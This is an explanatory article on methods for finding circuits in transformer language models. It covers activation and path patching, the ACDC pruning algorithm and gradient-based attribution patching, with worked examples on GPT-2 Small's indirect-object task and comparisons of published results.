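# Gradient-based and ablation-based attribution for finding circuits in transformer language models

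## Circuits, paired prompts and the effect of changing one part of a model

A circuit is a small set of a neural network's internal parts, and the connections between them, that carries out one particular behaviour. In a language model, that might be naming a country from its capital or making a verb singular or plural to match its subject. The search for circuits belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what algorithms trained networks run. One of the most studied circuits is in GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) identified 26 of the model's 144 attention heads as the circuit for working out which of two people in a sentence receives something.

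*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure in three steps. Researchers first pick a behaviour, write prompts that bring it out and choose a number that measures it. They then represent the model as a graph, choosing how finely to divide it. Last, they change parts of the graph and see how the number changes, so that they can remove the parts the behaviour does not need.

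### The model as a graph

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The softmax function turns these scores, called logits, into probabilities. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep a vector at each token position. This vector has several hundred numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls it the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, the vector that represents that token. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

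Attention heads and MLP layers do the adding. An attention head moves information between positions. It compares a "query" from the current position with a "key" from each earlier one, and copies a mixture of "values" from the positions that match best. An MLP layer is a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads followed by one MLP. The heads in a layer work in parallel, and each adds its output separately.

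Because the residual stream is a sum, the input of any component splits into terms, one for each component before it. Each term is an edge of the graph, so a head in the second layer has a direct edge to the MLP in the last layer. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports 32,491 edges in GPT-2 Small. Counting query, key and value as three separate inputs to each head gives this total, with 31,320 edges into heads, 1,014 into MLPs and 157 into the final logits. With one input per head, there would be 11,611 edges. Researchers can also divide the model more finely, into single neurons or a copy of each head per token position, which adds more edges.

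An activation is the value that a component produces on a particular prompt, and a forward pass is one run of the model from tokens to logits. For any number computed from the logits, the gradient with respect to an activation is the rate at which that number changes when the activation changes by a tiny amount. Back-propagation, which is also used in training, computes gradients by applying the chain rule from the output back to the input, reusing each layer's result for the layer below. A single backward pass gives the gradient for every activation in the model.

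### A sentence about Mary and John

The indirect object identification (IOI) task comes from Wang and colleagues. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store ...", and the correct next word is "Mary". The task is convenient because the answer is a single token and a short rule produces it: list the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found roughly follows that rule. "Duplicate token" heads mark the second "John" as a repeat. "S-inhibition" heads (S for subject) carry this mark to the end of the sentence, where it turns the attention of later "name mover" heads away from John. The name movers then copy the name they still attend to. Two "negative name mover" heads make the right answer less likely.

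Most work on IOI measures the behaviour by the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It averages 3.56 over 100,000 prompts in GPT-2 Small, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The model scores the right name above the wrong one on 99.3% of prompts. Other ways of counting success give lower rates. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) had the model write out its top choice, which was the right name on 92% of prompts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which uses IOI as its test case, reports 79.7%.

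Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference more than other metrics for two reasons. First, a component that raises the logits of all names equally doesn't change the difference, so the metric separates the choice between the two people from the general expectation that a name comes next. Second, the logit difference is additive, like the residual stream. A component that contributes +1 is measured as +1 whatever the rest of the model has done, whereas adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by one percentage point or forty, depending on the starting point. However, on a prompt where the model favours the wrong name, a change that merely scrambles the computation brings the two logits closer together, which looks like partial recovery. For behaviours without a single right and wrong answer, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler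 divergence instead, which compares the model's whole output distribution before and after a change.

The prompt about Mary and John is the clean prompt. It is paired with a corrupted prompt of similar wording and length, in which the reason for the answer is removed or reversed. Hanna and colleagues remove it by changing the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally". Nothing in the prompt then makes Mary or John the more likely recipient, so the model gives the two names about equal probability and the logit difference falls to around zero. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, reverse it by changing the second "John" to "Mary", so the right answer becomes "John" and the logit difference should turn negative. These are different experiments because only the second corrupted prompt has a definite answer.

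### Replacing an activation

Ablating a component means replacing its activation with another value and computing the later layers from that value. Four replacement values are common.

The simplest replacement for a component's output is zero. But zero has no special meaning inside a network, and later components may depend on a head's average output as a kind of constant. Wang and colleagues found the results of zero ablation noisy. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a reference set of prompts, which keeps what those prompts have in common and removes what varies, so the choice of reference set matters. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over ordinary IOI prompts would still carry the information that some name occurs twice.

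A learned constant is a fixed vector found by optimisation. Mueller and colleagues fit such vectors by minimising the model's prediction error on the task, so that the replacement harms performance about as little as a constant can.

The fourth replacement is the component's own value on the corrupted prompt, and using it is called activation patching. The model produces this value on a natural sentence, and swapping it in disturbs only what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of pairing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds components that track which leader is named, but not components that would act the same for both, such as those that make the answer a country. The choice among the four replacements can change which components look important.

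With *m* for the metric, the patching effect of a component *c* is

effect(*c*) = *m*(clean prompt, with *c* set to its corrupted value) − *m*(clean prompt)

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives a general form of this, in which any measure of difference can replace the subtraction. Measuring the effect takes three runs. The first processes the corrupted prompt and stores its activations, the second processes the clean prompt and records *m*, and the third repeats the clean prompt with one component's activation replaced by its stored value. A strongly negative effect means that the component was supporting the right answer. The first two runs are needed only once, but the third must be repeated for each component.

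Wang and colleagues showed how large such effects can be and how much they depend on the corrupted prompt. They patched the four S-inhibition heads together, using activations from sentences altered in different ways. The average logit difference before patching was 3.55. The names in the table are illustrative.

| Corrupted prompt | What it alters | Logit difference after patching | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
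| When Alice and Bob went …, Bob gave … | the names, in the same places | 2.45 | −1.10 |
| When John and Mary went …, John gave … | the order of the first two names | −0.99 | −4.54 |
| When Mary and John went …, Mary gave … | who does the giving | −3.16 | −6.71 |

In the middle row, the corrupted and clean prompts have the same right answer, "Mary", yet the patch makes the model prefer "John". The S-inhibition heads evidently pass on where the repeated name first appeared, more than which name it was. The patch moves that information into a sentence with the other word order, where it points to the wrong person.

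Patching also works on a single edge. The input to a later component is a sum of contributions from earlier components, so an experimenter can replace one contribution with its corrupted value in that input alone. This distinguishes a head that acts on the output directly from one that acts only through another head.

### Which run receives the patch

The formula above describes noising, in which researchers put corrupted values into the clean run. In denoising, they put clean values into the corrupted run and measure how far this restores the right answer. Zhang and Nanda divide the recovery by the full gap between the clean and corrupted runs, so 0 means no recovery and 1 means complete recovery.

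Heimersheim and Nanda show that noising and denoising can identify different components. Suppose a component C gives the right output only if both A and B send it the right signal. Noising either A or B breaks the behaviour, so both turn up in the results. Denoising A alone restores nothing, because B is still corrupted. If either signal is enough for C, noising A alone has no effect, because B still sends the right signal, while denoising A restores the behaviour. Noising thus finds what is necessary and denoising what is sufficient. Real transformers have both arrangements. A head that depends on an earlier head resembles the first, and redundant heads resemble the second. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score other models' answers, still offers noising and denoising with these interpretations, and adds zero ablation for cases where no paired prompt exists.

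### Testing a whole circuit

A patching effect concerns one component or edge. To propose a circuit is to make a claim about many edges together, and the usual test is to leave the circuit's edges clean, ablate everything outside it and see how much of the behaviour survives. The result is the circuit's faithfulness. Definitions vary; Mueller and colleagues use a ratio:

faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(empty)) / (*m*(model) − *m*(empty))

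Here *m*(model) is the metric for the untouched model, *m*(circuit) is the metric with everything outside the circuit ablated, and *m*(empty) is the metric with everything ablated. When the replacement values come from the paired prompt, ablating everything is the same as running the model on the corrupted prompt. A faithfulness of 0 means the circuit recovers nothing, and a faithfulness of 1 means it matches the full model.

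The full model scores 3.56 and the 26-head circuit scores 3.10. If the empty circuit scores 0, faithfulness is 3.10 / 3.56, or 0.87. If the empty circuit instead scores −3.56, as it might with a corrupted prompt that swaps the two people, the same circuit score gives a faithfulness of 6.66 / 7.12, or 0.94. A faithfulness score therefore means little without the corrupted prompt and the type of ablation used to compute it.

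The ratio can also exceed 1. A circuit that leaves out the negative name movers can score higher than the full model, which makes it look better than a more accurate circuit. Wang and colleagues also tried a smaller circuit that left out the negative name movers and a group of reserve heads that take over when the main name movers fail. Its score was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than that of their 26-head circuit. But when they knocked out more heads in both the small circuit and the full model, the full model's performance dropped much less, so the small circuit was missing parts that the model could use.

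### Measuring every edge, or estimating them all

Exact patching makes each change and measures the result. It needs a forward pass for each edge, which on GPT-2 Small means 32,491 passes for every pair of prompts, and both the number of edges and the computation per pass grow with the size of the model. Searches such as ACDC, which removes edges one at a time, require this computation. Ferrando and colleagues note that gradients can be used to score every edge with just two forward passes and one backward pass. These scores are estimates, because a gradient describes the response to a tiny change, and swapping "John" for "Sally" is not tiny.

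In this form, both methods score each edge while leaving the others unchanged. If two heads are redundant, noising either one alone can have nearly no effect, even though noising both makes the behaviour collapse. Separate scores, however exact, can't show that the two heads belong together. The remaining questions are how far the fast estimates can replace the slow measurements, and how to use either set of scores to select a group of edges that produces the behaviour on its own.

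## Finding a circuit by exact intervention

The most direct way to find a circuit is to patch each edge separately, rank the edges by the size of their effects and keep those with the largest. Every test starts from the intact model, so the tests can run in any order or in parallel. But the selected edges may not work as a group. This method can exclude all the edges in a redundant set, and it can keep an edge without keeping any complete path from that edge's target to the output.

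Researchers who look for circuits by hand therefore tend to work backwards from the output, identifying at each stage the earlier components that feed into the parts they have already found.

### Path patching

Path patching confines a change to chosen routes through the model. Wang and colleagues introduced it in their work on IOI. To test whether a head *h* acts directly on a later component *r*, they use four forward passes:

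1. Run the clean prompt and store the activations.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and store the activations.
3. Run the clean prompt again with *h* at its corrupted value and every other head frozen at its clean value. Record the value that *r* would take.
4. Run the clean prompt with only *r* changed, to the recorded value, and measure the logit difference.

Freezing the other heads blocks every route from *h* to *r* that passes through one of them. The MLPs stay unfrozen, so an effect that travels through an MLP still counts as direct. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the MLPs are left unfrozen because IOI mostly requires moving information between positions, which only attention can do.

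The search begins with the final logits as *r* and tries each head as *h*. Heads with large effects become the new receivers, and the search moves to the heads before them. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), by Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien, applies the same procedure to heads and MLPs. Its prompts look like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 Small should complete with a number above 17. The corrupted prompts use a year ending in 01, so that almost any number would be a correct completion.

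Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of routes from input to output. Suppose a network has two layers, *f*₀ and *f*₁, and each adds its output to its input. The network computes

*f*₁(*f*₀(*x*) + *x*) + *f*₀(*x*) + *x*

The input *x* appears four times, once for each route through the network. Giving each appearance its own copy of the input makes it possible to corrupt one route alone:

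*f*₁(*f*₀(*x*₃) + *x*₂) + *f*₀(*x*₁) + *x*₀

Suppose *f*₀ doubles its input and *f*₁ squares its input, with a clean input of 1 and a corrupted input of 0. The clean output is 9 + 3 = 12. Corrupting *x*₃ alone lowers it to 4, and corrupting *x*₁ alone lowers it to 10. So *f*₀ contributes 8 through *f*₁ and 2 directly. Patching the whole output of *f*₀ would show only the combined effect of 10.

A claim about a circuit then becomes a list of routes that matter, and researchers test it by corrupting all the other routes and checking whether the output changes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied this test to induction, the tendency to repeat earlier text. For example, a model may complete "N" with "athan" if "Nathan" appeared earlier. In the standard explanation, a "previous token" head labels each token with the one before it, and an "induction" head finds the token whose label matches the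 current token and copies it. In a two-layer model without MLPs, the routes in the simplest version of this explanation accounted for only 28.2% of the induction heads' effect on prediction error. Adding routes through first-layer heads that attend to their own position raised the figure to 48.6%, so even the expanded explanation, though correct in outline, left out about half of the effect.

There are too many routes to test them all. Each layer in the toy network doubles the number of routes, and in a transformer the number also grows exponentially with depth. Automated searches therefore usually work with edges instead.

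### How ACDC works

Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), by Conmy and colleagues, automates the backward search. It takes a graph of the model, a set of clean and corrupted prompts, and a threshold τ. At every stage there is a current circuit, *H*. Edges in *H* carry their clean values and all other edges carry their corrupted ones. The score is the KL divergence between the full model's output distribution and that of *H*, averaged over the prompts. The algorithm runs as follows:

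1. Let *H* be the whole graph, so the divergence is 0.
2. Order the nodes from output to input.
3. Take the next node and one of the edges that enter it.
4. Remove that edge provisionally, by giving it its corrupted value.
5. Rerun the model and compute the new divergence.
6. If the divergence has risen by less than τ, make the removal permanent. Otherwise restore the edge.
7. Test the node's other incoming edges in the same way, then move upstream to the next node.

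This example uses a graph with four nodes: the input, two heads A and B in the same layer, and the output. The heads do the same job, and either one alone is enough to produce the right answer. The numbers below are invented, and τ is 0.10.

| Edge tested | Divergence before | Divergence without the edge | Rise | Decision | Rise if only this edge is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B → output | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 | remove | 0.03 |
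| A → output | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.87 | keep | 0.04 |
| input → output | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.02 | remove | 0.02 |
| input → B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | remove | 0.03 |
| input → A | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.87 | keep | 0.04 |

ACDC returns the chain from the input through A to the output, with a divergence of 0.05. The last column gives each edge's score when the edges are scored independently. All five scores are below the threshold, so independent scoring would discard the entire circuit, and the divergence would be 0.92. ACDC avoids this because it tests A's edge after removing B's, when the model has no substitute for A.

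The same feature makes the result depend on the order in which ACDC tests edges. If ACDC had tested A's edge first, it would have removed A and kept B. Conmy and colleagues saw this in a small artificial transformer with two interchangeable heads, where ACDC dropped whichever head it tested first. The final circuit works, but a reader can't tell from it that a second head could do the same job.

The published ACDC algorithm compares each removal with the current circuit, but some descriptions do not make this clear. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define ACDC's test by an edge's effect on the full model. Taken literally, that is the independent score in the last column, which could not depend on pruning order. Yet they also list sensitivity to pruning order among ACDC's limitations.

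The threshold limits the damage from each removal but not the total. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC with τ = 0.000251 on Pythia-410M, whose graph has 80,581 edges. The resulting circuit had a divergence of 0.29, more than a thousand times the threshold, because thousands of small increases had added up. A low threshold does not guarantee a faithful circuit, so the finished circuit must be tested separately.

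### How many passes ACDC needs

A graph with *n* edges has 2ⁿ possible subgraphs. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes this search space as the main obstacle to circuit discovery, and ACDC's one-by-one deletion of edges as a way around it. ACDC tests each edge at most once and never revisits a decision, so it needs at most about *n* passes for each batch of prompts. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) writes the amount of computation as a sum over the edges examined. Because nearly every component has an edge to every later one, the number of edges grows roughly quadratically with the number of components, not exponentially.

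In practice the count can be well below *n*. Once a component has lost all its outgoing edges, nothing that enters it can affect the output, so a program can drop its incoming edges without testing them. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, ran ACDC for ten behaviours on a graph of GPT-2 Small with about 32,000 edges. ACDC used between 3,401 passes (for completing acronyms) and 19,940 (for completing Python documentation). Unlike independent scoring, ACDC must run its passes in sequence, because each test depends on the decisions before it.

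### The 2023 experiments

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC mainly on behaviours that people had already traced by hand. In their best-known result, for Greater-Than, ACDC selected 68 of GPT-2 Small's roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the hand-found circuit, and they covered all five of its component types. But the hand-found circuit had 262 edges in their encoding, so ACDC recovered only about a quarter of it. Some of the missing edges may not matter, because the encoding joined every member of one group of components to every member of the next.

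On IOI, a run with τ = 0.0575 returned nine heads, all from the 26-head circuit, but missed the negative name movers. The run took eight minutes on one A100 GPU. Lowering τ to 0.00398 added negative heads, but the circuit grew to 443 edges and included heads that the manual analysis had not identified. When the search maximised the logit difference, it found no negative name movers at any threshold, because removing them raises the logit difference.

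Conmy and colleagues varied τ so that their comparison of methods wouldn't depend on one threshold, and plotted the share of hand-found edges recovered against the share of other edges wrongly included. The area under this curve (AUC) is 1 for perfect recovery and about 0.5 for random guessing. They compared ACDC with two older methods, which they adapted to the task. Subnetwork Probing uses gradient descent to train a mask over the model's components, balancing performance against the number kept. Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP) ranks components by a gradient-based score and keeps the top ones. Both methods choose components and then include every edge between them, which puts them at a disadvantage when scored on edges.

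| Task | Metric | ACDC, corrupted values | ACDC, zeros | Subnetwork Probing, corrupted values | HISP, corrupted values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | KL divergence | 0.982 | 0.906 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
| Greater-Than | KL divergence | 0.853 | 0.701 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| IOI | KL divergence | 0.869 | 0.539 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| Docstring | logit difference | 0.972 | 0.929 | 0.942 | 0.821 |
| Greater-Than | probability difference | 0.461 | 0.491 | 0.812 | 0.706 |
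| IOI | logit difference | 0.589 | 0.447 | 0.707 | 0.836 |
| tracr-xproportion | squared error | 0.679 | 1.000 | 0.525 | 0.679 |
| tracr-reverse | squared error | 0.200 | 1.000 | 0.193 | 0.577 |

With KL divergence and corrupted values, ACDC had the highest AUC on all three language tasks. With each task's own metric, it scored below the other two methods on Greater-Than and IOI. The 68-edge circuit, ACDC's most quoted success, came from one of these weaker settings, using the probability difference with τ = 0.01585. That threshold worked well, but across thresholds ACDC did worse than chance in this setting.

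The order in which ACDC visited edges also affected its results. In a two-layer model trained on ordinary text, it found better induction circuits when it visited each layer's heads in ascending order rather than the descending order used in the other experiments.

The Docstring results cast doubt on judging ACDC by how well it recovers the reference circuit. The task is to predict the next argument name in a Python function's documentation, and the full model has an average logit difference of 0.48. The 37-edge reference circuit scores −1.6, so on average it gives a wrong name a higher logit than the correct one. At τ = 0.095, ACDC found a very similar circuit with 34 edges and a score of −1.7. At τ = 0.005, it kept 258 edges, and that circuit scored 0.58. A high AUC on this task means that ACDC recovers the circuit that people traced, even where that circuit does not perform the task.

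ACDC did better on networks with shuffled weights, which have lost the behaviour and so should contain no circuit for it. It was less prone to false discoveries than HISP and Subnetwork Probing, which could still find subgraphs that scored well on some of these networks, most easily when the methods replaced activations with zeros.

### What the tracr failures meant

The last two rows of the table come from tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. One program reverses a list, and the other gives the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". Because the programs are known, the circuits should be known too. ACDC did badly on both when it replaced activations with corrupted values, but it recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros.

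Miller and colleagues traced the discrepancy to the reference circuits. In the proportion model, one edge from the input to an attention head carries only token positions. These are the same in the clean and corrupted prompts, so swapping in the corrupted value changes nothing, and ACDC correctly removes the edge. Replacing the value with zero erases the positions and breaks the computation. Conmy and colleagues had defined the correct circuit as the edges needed under zero ablation, but then searched for it with corrupted values. When Miller and colleagues instead defined it as the edges needed under corrupted values, ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly. So did the other two methods, which Miller and colleagues had adapted to score edges.

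This explains ACDC's failure on tracr but doesn't make ACDC reliable elsewhere. A trained language model has no source program to check against, so the reference is a circuit that another researcher found with a particular type of ablation. In their course notes *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Atkinson and Prakash (2024) call the recovery results relatively poor and attribute ACDC's fame mainly to the idea that circuit discovery can be automated and scored against known circuits. The tracr and Docstring results complicate that scoring. The AUC can mislead even with a good reference, because it averages over circuits of every size. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, a graph-learning method had an AUC similar to ACDC's but recovered fewer correct edges when circuits were limited to the size of the reference.

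### Faster code and learned searches

Miller and colleagues also released AutoCircuit, a software library that patches edges more efficiently. When they ran ACDC on a two-layer model with half a million parameters, AutoCircuit was much faster than the original code. The original code's running time depended heavily on how many edges the circuit kept, unlike AutoCircuit's. The library makes each test faster but doesn't change ACDC's sequence of tests.

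Makou and colleagues used AutoCircuit to run ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, after the original ACDC code had failed on Pythia. They preferred ACDC to faster gradient-based rankings because edges scored independently may not connect into a working circuit. On their task of copying a repeated sequence, ACDC's circuits kept 79–99% of the full model's accuracy for models above 160 million parameters, while circuits of the same size chosen by a gradient-based ranking kept 2–15%. The threshold still had to be chosen carefully, because moving it one step up or down in their series of 11 values changed the circuit's size by a factor of two to three.

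Another way to save time is to search fewer attention heads. *APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) first discards heads using a pruning score that is quick to compute, then runs path patching on the rest. The score multiplies the size of a head's weights by the difference between its clean and corrupted activations, so heads that respond to the change of prompt score higher. The method removed 56% of heads on average and cut the time needed for path patching by 60–93%, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Pruning alone could not replace path patching, because it needed larger circuits to reach the same performance. On GPT-2 Small, it also kept only about 86% of the heads that path patching had selected. To reduce such losses, *APP* searches every head that survives either this score or an older one that ignores the corrupted prompt.

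Khadka's MechRL uses reinforcement learning to train a neural network to search for circuits by pruning GPT-2 Small's graph. At each step the network can stop, cut 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, or cut all the edges leaving one component. MechRL then evaluates the new circuit with one forward pass, rewarding the network for removing edges and penalising it heavily if faithfulness falls below a target. After training on twelve variants of IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring, the network transferred to all seven new behaviours Khadka tested. Further training on each behaviour made the circuits smaller while maintaining or improving their faithfulness.

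ACDC still found smaller circuits than MechRL for nine of the ten behaviours compared. It needed 211 edges for IOI, compared with MechRL's 1,123, and 84 for Greater-Than, compared with 464. The exception was naming a country's capital, where ACDC didn't reach a faithfulness of 0.9 at any threshold Khadka tried. Its best was 0.72, while MechRL reached 0.89 with 650 edges.

MechRL also does not save computation at this scale. Running the trained network takes about 2,500 passes per behaviour, against an average of about 8,300 for ACDC, but the initial training takes around 600,000. MechRL would have to be used on roughly a hundred behaviours before its total number of passes matched ACDC's. The extra training that produces its smallest circuits takes another 40,000 passes for each new behaviour, so with that step MechRL always needs more passes than ACDC.

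MechRL's learned search also covers only the 3,000 candidate edges picked by an initial gradient-based ranking, so it can't recover any edge outside that list. Khadka left out induction because its circuit in GPT-2 Small is so spread out that the list would have needed about 16,000 edges.

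## Estimating the effect of every connection from one backward pass

Exact patching needs a forward pass for each edge, and ACDC must run its passes one after another. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* describes a shortcut he worked out at Anthropic in early 2022. It estimates every patching effect from the same two forward passes and one backward pass. The underlying mathematics is older, and Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, credit it to Figurnov and colleagues (2016) and Molchanov and colleagues (2017) as well as to Nanda.

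### A straight line in place of a rerun

Take one component, with activation *a* on the clean prompt and *a*′ on the corrupted prompt. If everything else about the clean run stays fixed, the metric is a function of this activation alone, and a Taylor expansion gives its value after patching:

*m*(*a*′) = *m*(*a*) + (*a*′ − *a*) · ∇*m*(*a*) + ½ (*a*′ − *a*)ᵀ *H* (*a*′ − *a*) + …

Here ∇*m*(*a*) is the gradient, which has one slope for each number in the activation. The matrix *H*, called the Hessian, holds the second derivatives, which describe how those slopes change as the activation moves. The patching effect is *m*(*a*′) − *m*(*a*). Attribution patching (AtP) keeps the first-order term and drops the rest:

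effect(*c*) ≈ (*a*′ − *a*) · ∇*m*(*a*)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that the calculation fits in one line of code, with a sum over token positions at the end.

The dropped terms would be negligible for a tiny change, even if the function curves. But a patch moves the activation from its value on one prompt to its value on the other. Because the gradient gives only the slope at the starting point, AtP assumes that the metric changes almost linearly over that whole distance.

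The formula above estimates the effect of noising, because the slope comes from the clean run. Nanda's own version estimates the effect of denoising. He back-propagates through the corrupted run and multiplies the resulting slope by the change from corrupted to clean values. The two versions approximate different experiments, so their scores can differ even when both approximations are good.

Because the estimates are linear, an attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores, and a head's total score is the sum of its scores at each token position. Exact effects generally don't add up this way, for example when heads are redundant. Nanda warns against adding the estimates across layers, because an early head's score already includes the part of its effect that passes through later heads.

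### One gradient per receiver, one difference per sender

Patching the edge from *u* to *v* changes the input of *v* and nothing else directly. If *z*_u is the clean output of *u* and *z*′_u its corrupted output, the input of *v* moves by *z*′_u − *z*_u. The first-order estimate is therefore

score(*u* → *v*) = (*z*′_u − *z*_u) · ∇_v *m*

where ∇_v *m* is the gradient of the metric with respect to the input of *v*. Hanna and colleagues write the same score with a loss, −*m*, in place of the metric, which reverses every sign but leaves the sizes unchanged.

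All edges into *v* share one gradient in this formula, because the input of *v* is a sum of earlier outputs and a small change to any one of them changes the sum by the same amount. The difference does not depend on *v*, because *u* adds a single output to the residual stream and every later component reads that output.

Many components read the residual stream at the same point, so the gradient with respect to the stream combines the effects of all of them. To isolate the effect of *v*'s input, Nanda suggests imagining that *v* reads from a private copy of the stream. The gradient with respect to this copy includes only effects that reach the output through *v*, and an ordinary backward pass computes this gradient using the chain rule.

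GPT-2 Small has 157 senders (the embedding, 144 heads and 12 MLPs) and 445 receiving inputs (three for each head, one for each MLP and one for the final logits). So 157 differences and 445 gradients are enough to score all 32,491 edges. A program can multiply a matrix of the differences by a matrix of the gradients, then ignore the products that pair a sender with a component it can't reach.

For a small example, let the vectors have two entries each:

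- *z*_u = (1, 0) and *z*′_u = (0, 2), so the difference is (−1, 2).
- The gradient at the input of *v* is (0.5, −0.25).
- The score is (−1)(0.5) + (2)(−0.25) = −1.0.

If the metric is the logit difference, we estimate that patching this edge lowers it by 1. We can use the same activation difference, (−1, 2), to score the edge from *u* to another component *w*. If the gradient at *w* is (0, 0.1), that edge scores 0.2, so patching it should slightly raise the logit difference in favor of the right answer.

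Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, turned these scores into a method for finding circuits, which they named edge attribution patching (EAP):

1. Run the corrupted prompt and store each sender's output.
2. Run the clean prompt, store each sender's output and compute the metric.
3. Back-propagate from the metric and store the gradient at each receiver's input.
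4. Subtract the clean outputs from the corrupted ones, and take the dot product of each difference with the gradient at every later receiver, summing over token positions.
5. Repeat for the other prompt pairs and average the results.
6. Rank the edges by absolute score and keep the top *k* as the circuit.

The fifth step can average either the signed scores or their absolute values across prompts. Suppose patching an edge raises the metric by 1 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half. The signed scores average to 0, so the edge drops out of the circuit. Syed and colleagues average the absolute scores, which gives 1 here, and Kramár and colleagues do the same for components. The drawback of absolute scores is that small random effects no longer average out to zero.

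Absolute values also matter in the final ranking. Hanna and colleagues note that ranking edges by how much they support the right answer would exclude those that work against it, such as edges from the negative name movers.

### Where a straight line should be good enough

Nanda expected AtP to work for small parts of the model, such as the output of one head, and to fail for large ones, such as the whole residual stream. One reason is LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream to a fixed size before it enters a component.

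A two-dimensional example shows the problem. Suppose the stream is (10, 0) and the rescaling gives it length 1, so the component's input is (1, 0). If a small patch moves the stream to (10, 1), the true input is about (0.995, 0.100), and the linear estimate is close, at (1, 0.1). But if a patch replaces the entire stream with (0, 10), the true input is (0, 1), while the linear estimate is (1, 1). The gradient along the stream's current direction is zero, because stretching the stream and then rescaling it changes nothing. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, this rarely matters for a patch to one head, because the resulting change is usually almost perpendicular to the stream, but a change to the whole stream usually isn't. Nanda had expected almost perfect estimates for patches to the stream near the last layer, since little computation remains there, and was surprised at how inaccurate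 LayerNorm made them.

Large activations also carry several features at once, and later components may combine them. A name mover head, for example, depends on both which name is repeated and where each name appears. Suppose a component computes the product *xy* of two features, each equal to 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching both features lowers the product by 1, but the estimated drop is 2 because each slope is 1 and the scores add. If the gradient is taken on the corrupted run instead, both slopes are 0 and the estimate is no change. The estimate is exact when a patch changes only *x*, because the product is linear in *x*, and smaller patches are more likely to change only one of the features.

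The estimate is also likely to be poor at the embeddings, because the vocabulary is a discrete set of about 50,000 tokens and a point halfway between two token embeddings may not mean anything to the model. Nanda expected patches there to "work terribly", and expected the same at the first MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, which seems to act as an extension of the embedding.

His test on IOI mostly supported this. The estimates were poor for the residual stream and the first MLP layer, but good for individual heads and for their queries, keys, values and attention patterns. They were also good for the outputs of the other attention and MLP layers, so a whole layer can be small enough to estimate well, depending on how much of the residual stream it supplies.

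Patching a single edge changes less than patching a whole component, which makes the approximation even more plausible. Nanda's edge scores on IOI were close to zero for most pairs of heads, and some of the largest belonged to known parts of the circuit. For instance, one S-inhibition head received strong input from two induction heads and a duplicate token head, and sent its output to the queries of several name movers.

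Nanda proposed AtP as a way to generate hypotheses, with exact patching to check the highest-scoring candidates. Overestimating a component's effect does little harm, since exact patching will correct the error. Missing an important component is worse, and this can happen when the gradient is nearly flat at the starting point (saturation) or when positive and negative effects cancel.

### Why every edge scores zero under KL divergence

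The choice of metric can also defeat the method completely. ACDC recovered known circuits best with KL divergence, but EAP cannot use it.

Before any patch, the model's output distribution is identical to the clean one, so the divergence is 0. Because the divergence is smooth and never negative, this is a minimum, and the gradient there is zero. The gradient with respect to the logits is the patched distribution minus the clean one, which is a vector of zeros on the clean run. The chain rule multiplies everything further back by this vector, so every edge in any model scores exactly 0.

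The true effects can still be large. Suppose the clean run gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and a patch raises the first token's logit by 2 relative to the second's. The probabilities become 0.88 and 0.12, and the divergence rises from 0 to 0.43. EAP estimates no change because the divergence has zero slope at the clean run. If the metric is instead the logit difference, the same patch changes it by 2, and its slope at the clean run is not zero.

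Syed and colleagues avoided the problem by using a metric specific to each task, such as the logit difference. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) did the same when it used EAP for comparison on IOI and Greater-Than. Such metrics limit EAP to tasks where researchers can specify right and wrong answers.

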